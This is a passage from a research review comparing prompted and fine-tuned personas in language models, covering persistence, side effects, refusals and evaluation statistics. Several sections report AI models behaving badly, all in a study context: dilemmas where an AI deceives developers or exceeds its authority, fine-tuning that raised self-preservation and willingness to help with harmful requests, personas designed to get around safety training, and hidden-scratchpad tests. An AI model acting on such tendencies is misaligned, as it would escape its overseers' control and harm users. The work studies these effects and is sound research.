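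In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text, on a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the usual assistant manner. The drop often appeared at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. One short exchange that reminded the model of its identity as the assistant and gave an example of the expected kind of answer restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. Placebo exchanges suggest that part of this recovery came from a general reset rather than from the reminder's content.

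If a brief reminder is enough to maintain a prompted persona, a developer can repeat the trait near the latest message instead of relying on a system prompt thousands of words earlier. A comparison with training should include this version of prompting and give the trained model a neutral reminder of the same length.

None of these experiments compares a prompted trait with the same trait trained into the model over a long conversation. A researcher could test both models at the first, tenth and fortieth turn, using copies of the conversation. It would help to run the tests once with each model's own earlier answers in the context and again with plain answers from the original model. A model's own answers may strengthen the persona by giving it more examples to follow, while plain answers work against it.

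### Agent tasks

In July 2026, researchers who tested the released character-training adapters reported that the personas were much harder to recognise when the models worked as agents, acting through software tools, often for many steps without a person replying. They first repeated the original measurement with ten of the eleven personas and got similar results, with F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. They then gave the same models a long system prompt about tools and a task that ended with sending an email. When they ran the classifier on the email's text, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

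Some of the persona carried over, since the original models scored near chance and the versions with only the first stage of training scored between 0.18 and 0.26. But the drop may have several causes. The classifier was trained on chat answers, so it might miss sarcasm in an email. The model was also writing on behalf of someone else, who may want a plain email. Asking for the same emails in an ordinary chat would show how much of the drop comes from the kind of text and how much from the tools and the long prompt.

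The experiment also didn't test a prompted persona. Such a persona would at least have its instruction in the agent's context, although the instructions about tools might weaken its effect. The result is a reason not to assume that trained character carries over to every setting, but it isn't evidence that a prompt would do better.

In agents, a prompted persona has the added weakness of depending on software to keep sending the prompt. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated why Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, began referring to Paul as someone else one day in February 2026. Because of a fault, the surrounding software sent the persona only when a session began. Later turns still included the conversation history, but not the part of the system prompt that described Paul.

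Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault with one to fifteen automatic status checks before a user's message. None of 20 sessions failed when the software sent the persona on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it sent the persona only at the start. More status checks did not make failure more likely. Restoring the prompt in time for the user's message prevented failure in all ten sessions in each of two tests. In a third test, agents that had begun to treat Paul as someone else spoke as Paul again in all five sessions once the prompt was restored. In another 20 sessions, a conversation rich in details of the persona replaced the status checks, and the agent kept speaking as Paul without the prompt every time.

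After a user's correction, some agents chatted normally again, but none of 18 identified itself as Paul when asked who was speaking. Of the 17 agents that still had the prompt, 15 did. A test that looked only at tone could have counted these failures as recoveries.

The experiment tested one persona, Paul, on one model, and didn't include a fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning would have protected the persona from the missing text, since the weights don't depend on what the software sends. But the software's own system prompt stayed in place throughout, and a fine-tuned Paul might still have answered as the assistant described in that prompt.

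## What else changes besides the stated trait

A prompt or a training run aimed at one trait usually changes other traits too. These side effects are roughly similar in size for both methods, relative to how strongly each produces the intended trait. A prompt's side effects end when the developer deletes it, but training a model under one prompt can change how it answers under every other prompt.

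### A matrix of traits

A researcher can look for side effects by giving a model each trait in turn and scoring every trait each time. If $a$ is the trait given and $b$ the trait scored, each cell of the resulting matrix is

$$S_{ab} = E_b(\text{model given } a) - E_b(\text{control})$$

The controls are the same as for persistence. Here is a small matrix with invented numbers, on a judge's scale from 0 to 100:

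| Trait given | Change in sarcasm | Change in warmth | Change in bluntness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | +60 | −20 | +25 |
| Warmth | −5 | +40 | −30 |
| Bluntness | +10 | −35 | +50 |

The matrix's diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows the intended effects, and the other cells show the side effects. The sarcastic model also became 25 points blunter, while the blunt model became only 10 points more sarcastic, so side effects between two traits aren't always equal in both directions. Comparing a matrix for prompting with one for training, on the same traits and questions, shows whether the two methods have the same side effects. Neither matrix can show changes in traits that weren't measured.

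### How EigenBench scores a model

*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous 2026 submission to the International Conference on Machine Learning, built both matrices for the eleven personas of Maiya and colleagues, using Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers scored the models with a method from Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, in which language models judge one another's answers against a constitution:

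1. Two models answer the same scenario without knowing which constitution the judge will use.
2. A third model comments on each answer in the light of the constitution, then picks the better one or declares a tie. It judges the pair in both orders, and opposite verdicts count as a tie.
3. A statistical model fits a strength $s_{ij}$ for each answering model $j$ in the view of each judge $i$. The probability that the judge prefers $j$ to $k$ is proportional to $s_{ij}$, the probability of the reverse to $s_{ik}$, and the probability of a tie to $\lambda_i\sqrt{s_{ij}s_{ik}}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the judge's tendency to declare ties.
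4. The strengths give a table of trust, $T_{ij}$, in which each judge divides a total of 1 among the models. The final scores $t_j$ satisfy

$$t_j = \sum_i t_i\,T_{ij}$$

A judge's opinion therefore counts for more if its own answers score well. Suppose models A and B judge both themselves and each other. A gives 0.8 of its trust to itself and 0.2 to B, while B gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to itself. A plain average would give A 0.70, but the equation gives it 0.75 because A is the more trusted judge.

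With $N$ models, a model with trust $t_j$ has an Elo score of $1500 + 400\log_{10}(N t_j)$, which gives 1570 for A and 1380 for B. These scores rank models on one constitution, whereas the Elo scores in the revealed-preference test ranked traits within one model. A gain of 156 points means a model receives about 2.5 times as much trust as before, relative to the comparison model.

To check the method, Chang and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of human raters, who disagreed with the models about as much as with each other. They also used the method to rank 15 models on difficult science questions without giving it the correct answers, and the ranking had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.77 with the true one. But the scores depend on the scenarios. On a constitution about kindness, Grok 4 scored 1468 with questions from Reddit and 1559 with requests people had written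 for chatbots.

### Eleven personas, trained and prompted

Each run of the side-effects study used 200 moral dilemmas from a set written by a language model. In many of them, an AI system has to decide whether to deceive its developers or exceed its authority for a good cause. The judges were the persona models, the original Qwen, and three larger models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

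Training raised the target trait by 156 Elo on average. The largest gains were for sycophancy (+241), humour (+226) and the mathematical persona (+223), and the smallest was for goodness (+15). Prompting was less consistent. It worked well for humour, nonchalance, poeticism and sarcasm, but had much less effect on the loving, mathematical and misaligned personas. The mathematical prompt lowered the score on its own constitution by 26 points.

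The researchers suggest that some traits are harder to produce with a prompt, but they acknowledge that the dilemmas may not suit the mathematical and poetic personas. Under the mathematical persona's constitution, the model should use mathematical ideas only where they are relevant, and a dilemma about hiding data from city officials gives it little reason to. The prompted model may have followed the constitution by leaving them out, while the trained model mentioned them anyway.

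The weak result for the loving prompt doesn't hold on every model either. Chang and colleagues had tested the same constitution on Llama 3.1 8B, with the prompted and trained versions in one group. The original model scored 1426, the prompted version 1579 and the trained version 1573. In the side-effects study, the prompted models replaced the trained ones in a separate run, so the two groups had partly different judges. Comparing +223 with −26 is therefore less reliable than comparing scores within one group.

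Fine-tuning on any of the other ten constitutions, including the loving one, lowered the goodness score. The researchers think the original Qwen was already close to the highest score its earlier training could give it, so almost any change made it worse. With prompting, however, several personas, even the misaligned one, scored higher on goodness than the original model.

That isn't a benefit of the misalignment prompt, because the prompted model mostly didn't adopt the persona. In one scenario, it was offered an algorithm built on data collected without consent, and it talked about integrity and proposed contacting the original researchers. A prompt that fails to produce its own trait will tend to have few harmful side effects, so researchers should interpret the side effects together with the diagonal, which shows how strongly each prompt produced its own trait.

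The paper's introduction describes prompting as having "somewhat intensified side effects", but the detailed results for goodness and sarcasm suggest the opposite. Gains and losses cancel in a plain average over all the side effects, so a comparison should also average their absolute sizes.

### Did sarcasm training make the model misaligned?

Sarcasm training raised the misalignment score by 140 Elo, more than misalignment training did (+115). Misalignment training also raised the sarcasm score, by 52 Elo. The researchers found no such link when they prompted for sarcasm.

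The printed answers suggest that part of the result comes from the judge misreading sarcasm, which would make that part less alarming. In one scenario, another AI offers to help a traffic system hide its growing powers from the city. The sarcasm-trained model replies "Oh yes!" and then mocks the idea of becoming "an autonomous traffic dictator". Most people would take this as criticism of the plan, but the judge classified it as enthusiasm for concealment and scored it as misaligned. In another scenario, the model ridicules the question of whether to steal its creator's money to save a machine, then recommends a proper fail-safe. The judge classified this answer as an attempt to deflect responsibility.

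The sarcasm-prompted model's printed answer is easier to interpret. When asked about an AI that secretly collects a dying user's health data, the model jokes but clearly says that someone should shut the monitoring down. If the trained model uses heavier irony than the prompted one, the difference between the methods could come from judges missing that irony. A few selected answers can't show how often this happened. Human raters could check this by recording what each answer recommends, separately from its tone.

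The weighting of judges may add to the problem. EigenBench assumes that models that fit a constitution are good judges of it, which makes sense for kindness but not for misalignment. With a misalignment constitution, the most misaligned models get the most influence. The researchers suggest weighting all judges equally in such cases.

Another test doesn't support a general link between sarcasm training and safety problems on Qwen. In *Context Awareness*, the sarcastic Qwen resisted harmful training slightly better than the original, though the sarcastic Llama did far worse. Sarcasm training may well create a safety problem on some models, but +140 is not a reliable measure of its size. Even if the irony is harmless, mockery alone is a worse answer to a serious question.

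The paper is also unclear about which training it tested. Its main text describes the models as those Maiya and colleagues released after the full pipeline, but its appendix lists smaller adapters and checkpoints from the end of the DPO stage. This matters because side effects can change between stages. In a separate test of training a loving persona, most of the gain in the loving score came during DPO, while the goodness score fell. The loving score was highest after the final stage.

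### When a trained model also has a prompt

The researchers next combined the methods. They took models trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned, gave each of them each of the three prompts, and scored all nine combinations on all three constitutions. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the training and how much from the prompt:

| Scored for | Training | Prompt |
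|---|---|---|
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Sarcasm | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misalignment | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| All three pooled | 78.5% | 21.5% |

The prompt made little difference to how loving the models were, but a loving prompt removed most of the misaligned and sarcastic behaviour that training had produced. The researchers find this encouraging for safety. The pooled figure doesn't show this range. It also isn't a simple average of the three traits, which would be 69.7% for training, presumably because pooling gives more weight to traits whose scores vary more.

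The calculation also leaves out variation that comes from a particular combination. Suppose four combinations have these misalignment scores, which are invented:

| | Loving prompt | Misaligned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loving training | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned training | 0 | 200 |

A third of the total variation comes from the combination of training and prompt, because the score rises only when the training is paired with a matching prompt. The reported split would leave this out and assign 50% to each, because the averages for the two kinds of training are 0 and 100, and so are the averages for the two prompts.

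The percentages also don't measure how powerful training is in general. Chang and colleagues made a similar calculation for five leading models, each with five prompts, such as a Taoist and a corporate persona. The prompt accounted for 79% of the variation and the choice of model for 21%, nearly the reverse of the split in the side-effects study. The choice of model accounted for less because those models differed only in their ordinary training, while the side-effects study compared models trained towards very different personas. Each split depends on which models and prompts the researchers included, and the 78.5% comes from one small model and one set of dilemmas.

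### Twenty-four traits and training on nothing in particular

The October 2026 study by Hunter and colleagues is broader, with 24 traits and four methods. For each trait they raised, they scored all 24 in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before chat training, or Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They call a change in any trait other than the one they raised "spillover". To compare traits, they converted the judge's scores to log-odds and divided by each trait's standard deviation, so the changes below are in standard deviations.

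Spillover onto other traits was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the target trait, and stronger effects on the target usually came with more spillover. This held for every method, including system prompts. Comparing a strong trained persona with a weak prompted one will therefore tend to show fewer side effects from prompting, regardless of how the methods differ at equal strength.

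Prompting and supervised fine-tuning also tended to affect the same traits. Across pairs of traits in the same model, the spillover from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.58. Spillover from fine-tuning correlated more strongly with spillover from fine-tuning another model on the same data (0.71), and less strongly with spillover from reinforcement learning with GRPO (0.42). A developer could use a prompt to get a first idea, before training, of what fine-tuning might change, but would still have to test the fine-tuned model.

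Some of the side effects are hard to guess. Fine-tuning for cooperation made the models more willing to help with harmful requests (+0.84) and less caring towards the user (−0.52). Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient increased its self-preservation by 1.10. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the side effects from descriptions of the traits, its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the actual effects. In a related test, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked machine learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 datasets. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading model was right 86% of the time.

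Much of the spillover has little to do with the target trait. On Qwen3.5-9B, Hunter and colleagues' training on "nothing in particular" moved traits about half as far as the average spillover from training on other traits. The share was smaller for the three changes they single out:

| Change in Qwen3.5-9B | Average when training on other traits | Training on nothing in particular |
|---|---|---|
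| Claims to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Helps with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Cares about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

If a model fine-tuned to be loving scored 0.99 lower on some aspect of caring, about a third of the drop could come from fine-tuning itself, regardless of the trait. The rest wouldn't necessarily come from the loving trait, because the middle column is an average over many unrelated traits.

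The average spillover also moved Qwen3.5-9B towards its base version. Across the 24 traits, the spillover correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and chat versions. One explanation is that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the character that chat training gave the model. A system prompt can override the effects of chat training, but it doesn't change the weights.

However, training on harmless data doesn't always have a measurable effect. *Objective Matters* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B after training on school mathematics problems. With small and medium amounts of training, the model's tendency to choose narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic answers changed only modestly, mostly within the range of chance. The two studies used different models, data and measures, which could explain why their results differ.

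Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. Their data also can't isolate one trait perfectly, since any answer written to show cooperation shows other things too. A second judge agreed closely with the first (correlation 0.92).

### Refusals and reliability

A persona can change which requests a model refuses. In three models tested for *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026), some traits in the system prompt led the model to answer harmful requests more often, and some led it to refuse harmless ones more often. Ordinary roles and personality traits had these effects, as did roles designed to get around safety training.

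The same persona can have opposite effects on refusals under different methods. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared system prompts with activation steering on Llama 3.1 8B. When a system prompt set one careless persona, the model complied with unsafe requests, but it refused them when steering set the same persona. With a cooperative persona, the model refused politely under the system prompt but became too compliant under steering. The experiment didn't include fine-tuning, but it is a good reason to test safety separately under each method.

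Activation steering experiments also suggest that traits can be linked inside a model without further training. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) found that steering one Big Five trait in two models consistently changed others, even after the researchers removed the mathematical overlap between the steering directions.

Preparing the training data carefully doesn't remove the problem either. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on answers rewritten in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep every factual detail unchanged. The models still became less reliable and more sycophantic, which checking only the accuracy of the training answers would not have revealed. The equivalent test for prompting is to give the original model a warm system prompt and ask it the same factual questions as the fine-tuned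 model.

### How a reward for one persona spread

ChatGPT once offered a personality called "Nerdy", with a prompt that instructed the model to be playful and undercut pretension. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also rewarded answers that suited the personality when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains how this training affected its models more widely.

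After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed a larger increase and traced much of it to the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

An audit found that in 76.2% of datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. Training made these words more common with the Nerdy prompt, and more common without it by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 40 per thousand answers with the prompt, they might rise from 0.2 to 0.8 per thousand without it. The second increase is small in absolute terms, but a company with many users will notice it.

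Rewarding creature metaphors under the Nerdy prompt can also make them appear under other prompts, because the model uses the same weights whatever the prompt. Training could teach the model to use the metaphors only when the Nerdy prompt is present, but the reward did not discourage them elsewhere. Behaviour can stay tied to a cue, as it did with the tagged Voldemort in the experiments of Berczi and colleagues, but a developer has to test for that.

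OpenAI also describes a way for the habit to reach later models. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and the models' answers went into data for supervised fine-tuning, which made the word even more likely to appear. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and a search of its fine-tuning data turned up many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls and other creatures.

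The company retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the system prompt of Codex, its coding tool. The instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for clearly relevant creatures (quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, 2026). A prompt can thus suppress a side effect of training, but only where the developer includes it. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction.

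This is the company's own account, and it includes neither the underlying data nor a rerun of the training without the reward. The habit increased by matching amounts with and without the prompt, which is good evidence that it spread, but the evidence for how it reached GPT-5.5 is more circumstantial.

A study that tested such a model only with its trait prompt would miss the spread. Studies also need to test the model without that prompt and with prompts for other personas and tasks, because the effect may differ between them.

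### Volunteering its motives

Character training may also change how a model talks about itself. For *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification*, a researcher used DPO on 350 questions to train GPT-4.1 on the "goodness" constitution. The preferred answers came from GPT-4.1 with the constitution in its prompt, and the rejected ones came from the same model without it.

The trained model often said, unprompted, that its intentions were good. For instance, after saying it would accept being shut down to protect people, it added, "That's not just words". In one test, models received objectionable requests, were told that their answers might be used to train them, and could reason in a hidden scratchpad. A classifier checked the scratchpads for statements in which a model brings up its own motives and corrects a possible misreading of them, such as "not out of ego, but out of love".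 It found such statements in all of the trained model's scratchpads. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close, and the other models had much lower rates.

The result is early and covers one model and one constitution. The researcher describes the trained model as somewhat overfit and sometimes close to incoherent. The constitution also contains statements about motives, such as "My only desires are for the good of humanity", so the model may partly be repeating those statements. The researcher reports no result for GPT-4.1 with the same constitution in its system prompt. That prompt includes instructions to list the model's traits and reason about how to follow them, so the prompted model might explain its motives just as often. Training on a constitution with no statements about motives would show whether the habit comes from character training more generally.

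### Which side effects to measure

A fair comparison should run the same tests on both methods, including those for problems that researchers have so far found only with one of them. Alongside the capability benchmarks, these cover the main risks:

| Side effect | Test for prompted and trained models |
|---|---|
| Other traits | Score related, opposite and unrelated traits on questions that mention none of them |
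| Refusals | Count harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused |
| Reliability | Ask factual questions, with and without a user's mistaken opinion |
| Verbal habits | Look for words and phrases that became more common than in the control |
| Talk about itself | Count unrequested statements about motives, feelings or traits |
| Spread to other settings | Repeat the tests without the trait prompt and with unrelated prompts |

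The last test matters most for a model trained with its persona prompt present, as OpenAI's was, and is trivial for a model that has only been prompted.

The comparison should also match the strength of the intended trait, since stronger traits tend to have larger side effects. A researcher can weaken the stronger method until the trait scores match, and then compare everything else. This won't always be possible. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that showed a trait in 89% to 100% of answers, a range that steering the original models never reached. In that case, a study should report the side effects at each method's usual strength alongside the trait scores, and avoid claiming that either method has fewer side effects for the same trait strength.

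## How to analyse the results and what each pattern would show

Average scores alone are not enough to compare a prompted persona with a trained one. If one method scores higher, its lead may come from something other than the trait. It may also be smaller than the change that another training run or a reworded prompt would have caused.

### Reading the six averages

Suppose a researcher runs the six-condition design (three models, each with two system prompts) on 200 questions, and a judge scores sarcasm from 0 to 100. All the numbers are invented.

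| | Neutral prompt | Trait prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 20 | 71 |
| Neutral-trained weights | 24 | 69 |
| Trait-trained weights | 74 | 80 |

The trait-trained model scores 74 with a neutral prompt and the prompted model scores 71, so training leads by 3 points. But the neutral-trained model scores 24, while the original model scores 20. When each method is compared with its own control, training adds 50 points (74 − 24) and the prompt adds 51 (71 − 20), so the prompt leads by 1 point.

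A developer choosing between these two models should look at the 3 points, and a researcher who wants to know whether the trait has more effect through the weights should compare 50 with 51.

The trait prompt adds 45 points to the neutral-trained model's score but only 6 to the trait-trained model's. The scale's limit of 100 would explain only part of this difference, because the neutral-trained model started 76 points below the limit and gained 59% of them, while the trait-trained model started 26 below and gained 23%. If the judge never gives more than 85 in practice, the shares are 74% and 55%, which are much closer. Scoring a few answers that people have written to be as sarcastic as possible would show where the judge's real limit is.

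The researcher then repeats the 200 questions with "stop role-playing" added. The prompted model falls to 30 and the trait-trained model to 66, and the controls stay at 20 and 24. Persistence is

$$P_{\text{prompted}} = \frac{30-20}{71-20} = \frac{10}{51} \approx 0.20 \qquad P_{\text{trained}} = \frac{66-24}{74-24} = \frac{42}{50} = 0.84$$

If the request had also raised both controls by 8 points, the same scores of 30 and 66 would give a persistence of only 4% and 68%.

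### How certain is the three-point lead?

Both models answered the same questions, so the researcher should subtract one score from the other for each question and analyse the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis for any comparison of two models. For scores $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

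Some questions get sarcastic answers from any model, so the two sets of scores tend to rise and fall together, and subtracting one from the other removes the variation they share. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 25 and the correlation between them is 0.5, the differences also have a standard deviation of 25, and the standard error of the lead is $25/\sqrt{200}$, or about 1.8. Treating the scores as two unrelated samples would give a standard error of 2.5, and it would take twice as many questions to reduce that to 1.8.

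With a standard error of 1.8, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from −0.5 to 6.5. The researcher can narrow it by having each model answer every question several times and averaging the scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that after pairing, the randomness of the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models had to be 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, but only 2 to 4 points with both. Lowering the temperature makes the answers less random too, but Miller advises against it because it can also change the average score.

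The interval from −0.5 to 6.5 applies to one trained model and one system prompt. Another training run would have produced a slightly different model, because the random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the adapter. Another wording of the prompt would also have produced a different score. Suppose that the 74 is an average over three training runs, whose scores have a standard deviation of 4, and the 71 is an average over five paraphrases of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 6. The standard error becomes

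$$\sqrt{\frac{25^2}{200} + \frac{4^2}{3} + \frac{6^2}{5}} = \sqrt{3.1 + 5.3 + 7.2} \approx 4.0$$

The formula divides each source's variance by its own count, so adding questions reduces only the first term. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a fuller version that also covers judges and temperatures. In its simulations, conventional intervals missed the true value more often as the number of questions grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error from the prompt and judge stayed the same.

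| Change to the study | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 questions, 3 training runs, 5 wordings | 4.0 |
| 400 questions | 3.8 |
| Unlimited questions | 3.5 |
| 10 wordings | 3.5 |
| 6 training runs and 10 wordings | 3.1 |

Even a standard error of 4.0 makes the result look too certain, because three runs and five wordings give only rough estimates of how much runs and wordings vary. The usual correction, the Welch–Satterthwaite approximation, gives about nine degrees of freedom here and raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.26. The interval then runs from −6 to 12, so we can't tell from this study which method gives the stronger trait.

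The comparison of 50 with 51 is even less certain, because the neutral-trained model also varies between training runs. With three runs of that model and the same spread, the standard error is at least 4.6. But the trait-trained and neutral-trained models differ by 50 points, so we can safely conclude that training changed the default.

### How much do training runs and wordings vary?

A standard deviation of 4 between training runs is realistic for some measures. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy between training recipes. They then trained one LoRA configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They calculated that they would need about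 11 runs of each recipe to reliably detect a 6.3-point difference, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point difference.

Two of those runs nearly agree and one is far lower, so the problem may be an occasional bad run rather than steady variation. Trait scores may also be more stable than accuracy, but few studies check. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to test how the seed changes the cognitive biases of fine-tuned models, notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because training is expensive.

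The effect of a prompt's wording varies more from study to study. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tried three wordings of a role-play prompt that gave the same facts about a person. The wording changed models' scores for simulating human participants by up to 13.3 points. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) reworded an instruction to act as a native speaker of a language. The main effects mostly kept their direction, but their size and statistical significance changed. In Messing's data on safety ratings, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance. Researchers therefore have to measure the variation for the persona they are studying, which takes very little effort for prompts.

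Whether the interval should include this variation depends on the claim. If a developer is comparing one finished prompt with one finished model to see which is more sarcastic, the standard error of 1.8 is the right one, because neither will change. If the claim is that training gives a stronger trait than prompting, the run and wording are only examples, so the standard error is at least 4.0. Published studies often make this general claim with an interval that leaves the variation out.

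### Questions that resemble each other

The calculation above also assumes the 200 questions are independent. Suppose they cover only 40 situations, such as a cancelled train, each in five wordings. A model that is unusually sarcastic about the train in one wording will probably be unusually sarcastic in the others. If the differences between methods have a correlation of 0.3 within a situation, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$, and the first standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.6.

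Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating each situation as the independent unit. In one of Miller's examples, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

Testing several wordings is still useful, because a single one can be unrepresentative. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded mathematics problems without changing the answers. The model Phi-4 solved 93.4% of one set as originally worded, but only 38.2% of the problems in every wording. The second figure exaggerates the weakness, since one failure among many rewordings counts as a failure on the whole problem. But the drop is still a good reason to average over wordings, as long as the analysis doesn't count each wording as separate evidence.

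When a study collects several answers to each question, the researcher should average the scores for each question before analysing the results. Five answers to each of 200 questions give 1,000 scores, but the study still has only 200 questions. The eight general questions that researchers often use to detect emergent misalignment are an extreme case, because even thousands of answers come from only eight independent questions.

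The bootstrap gives all the intervals at once. The software draws a new set of 40 situations at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculates every difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each difference forms its interval. This also works for persistence, which is a ratio and has no simple formula for its standard error. The software can also redraw the training runs and wordings to include those sources of variation, though three runs are too few for this to work well. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such analyses, designed for scores paired by question and clustered by repeated answers.

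### Testing the measurement on itself

Before trusting a small difference between methods, a researcher can check that the whole procedure finds no difference where none exists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) did this for unintended changes in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100%. Models trained only on correct answers served as the reference, much as a neutral-trained model would. The main test used 30 questions, each worded six ways, to measure self-interest, meaning whether a model declines chances to gain resources or influence that its task doesn't need.

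Each model answered every prompt twice. Both sets of answers come from the same model, so the true difference between them is zero even if the judge is biased. Across 40 models and settings, the 95% interval for self-interest excluded zero twice, as expected by chance. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) had already used this test and found an average difference of −0.05 over 220 prompts, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.08.

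In a persona study, the null test is to have the prompted model answer the 200 questions again and calculate its "lead" over itself. If that lead is often as large as 3 points, a 3-point lead between the two methods may just be noise. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. The same weights and prompt produce both sets of answers, so the test can't detect variation between training runs or a judge that favours one method's style.

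Kaplan also found that the unmodified Qwen's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. That variation alone could explain the trained model's lead in the invented data, so the prompted and trained models should run on the same server instance.

He then scored the same replies twice and estimated that inconsistency in the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. The models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than making the judge more consistent.

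Kaplan measured how often one judge disagrees with itself, while Messing measured how much several judges disagree with one another. In Messing's safety data, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Both results can be true, because a judge can be perfectly consistent and still be stricter than the others. If it is equally strict with both methods, the strictness cancels when the researcher subtracts one method's score from the other's. But a judge that favours one method would still bias the comparison, so the study still needs human ratings.

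### Showing that two methods are about equal

The interval from −6 to 12 is compatible with no difference, but also with a 10-point lead for training. To support a claim that the methods are equal, the researcher needs an equivalence test, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes for psychologists. Like the non-inferiority test for capability, it needs a margin, but on both sides of zero, such as −5 to 5 points. It combines two tests, one of whether the data rule out a difference below −5 and one of whether they rule out a difference above 5. The methods count as equivalent if both tests succeed, which happens when the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and 5.

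In the invented study, the 90% interval runs from about −4 to 10, so the methods are neither clearly different nor clearly equivalent. With this standard error, the study couldn't have shown equivalence even if the observed difference had been zero, because the interval would still have extended 7 points in each direction. The researcher could have calculated this before starting. Ten training runs and fifteen wordings would lower the standard error to about 2.7, which is just enough to show equivalence when the observed difference is close to zero.

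Kaplan uses the same margin of 5 percentage points. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers differed from its reference by −1.2 points on self-interest, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to 0.9, so it passes the equivalence test. With reasoning off, the model trained on 25% harmful answers differed by −4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to 0.3. That difference is not significant at the usual level, but a drop of 9 points is possible. Kaplan had 5 points in mind when he planned the experiments but didn't formally fix the margin before measuring, which makes these results somewhat weaker as tests of equivalence.

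A margin should come from what people notice or care about. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients rate back pain on a 100-millimetre scale. Differences of less than 9 millimetres don't count as important, because 9 is where patients say they feel slightly better. A persona study could set its margin by showing people pairs of answers and finding the smallest gap in the judge's scores at which they reliably pick the more sarcastic answer.

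With enough data, a test can detect a difference that is too small to matter. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of whether repetition makes opinions seem truer, explains how one result can pass both a test for a difference and a test for equivalence. For example, a lead of 2 points with a standard error of 0.8 passes both, because its 95% interval (0.4 to 3.6) excludes zero and its 90% interval (0.7 to 3.3) lies well within the equivalence margin of 5 points.

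### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher comparing two personas can easily keep changing the prompt, judge or questions until one method wins, because many different choices are reasonable. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of the same experiment, varying choices such as the model, system prompt and treatment of outliers. The experiment tested whether models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, as people's often do. Depending on the version, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative.

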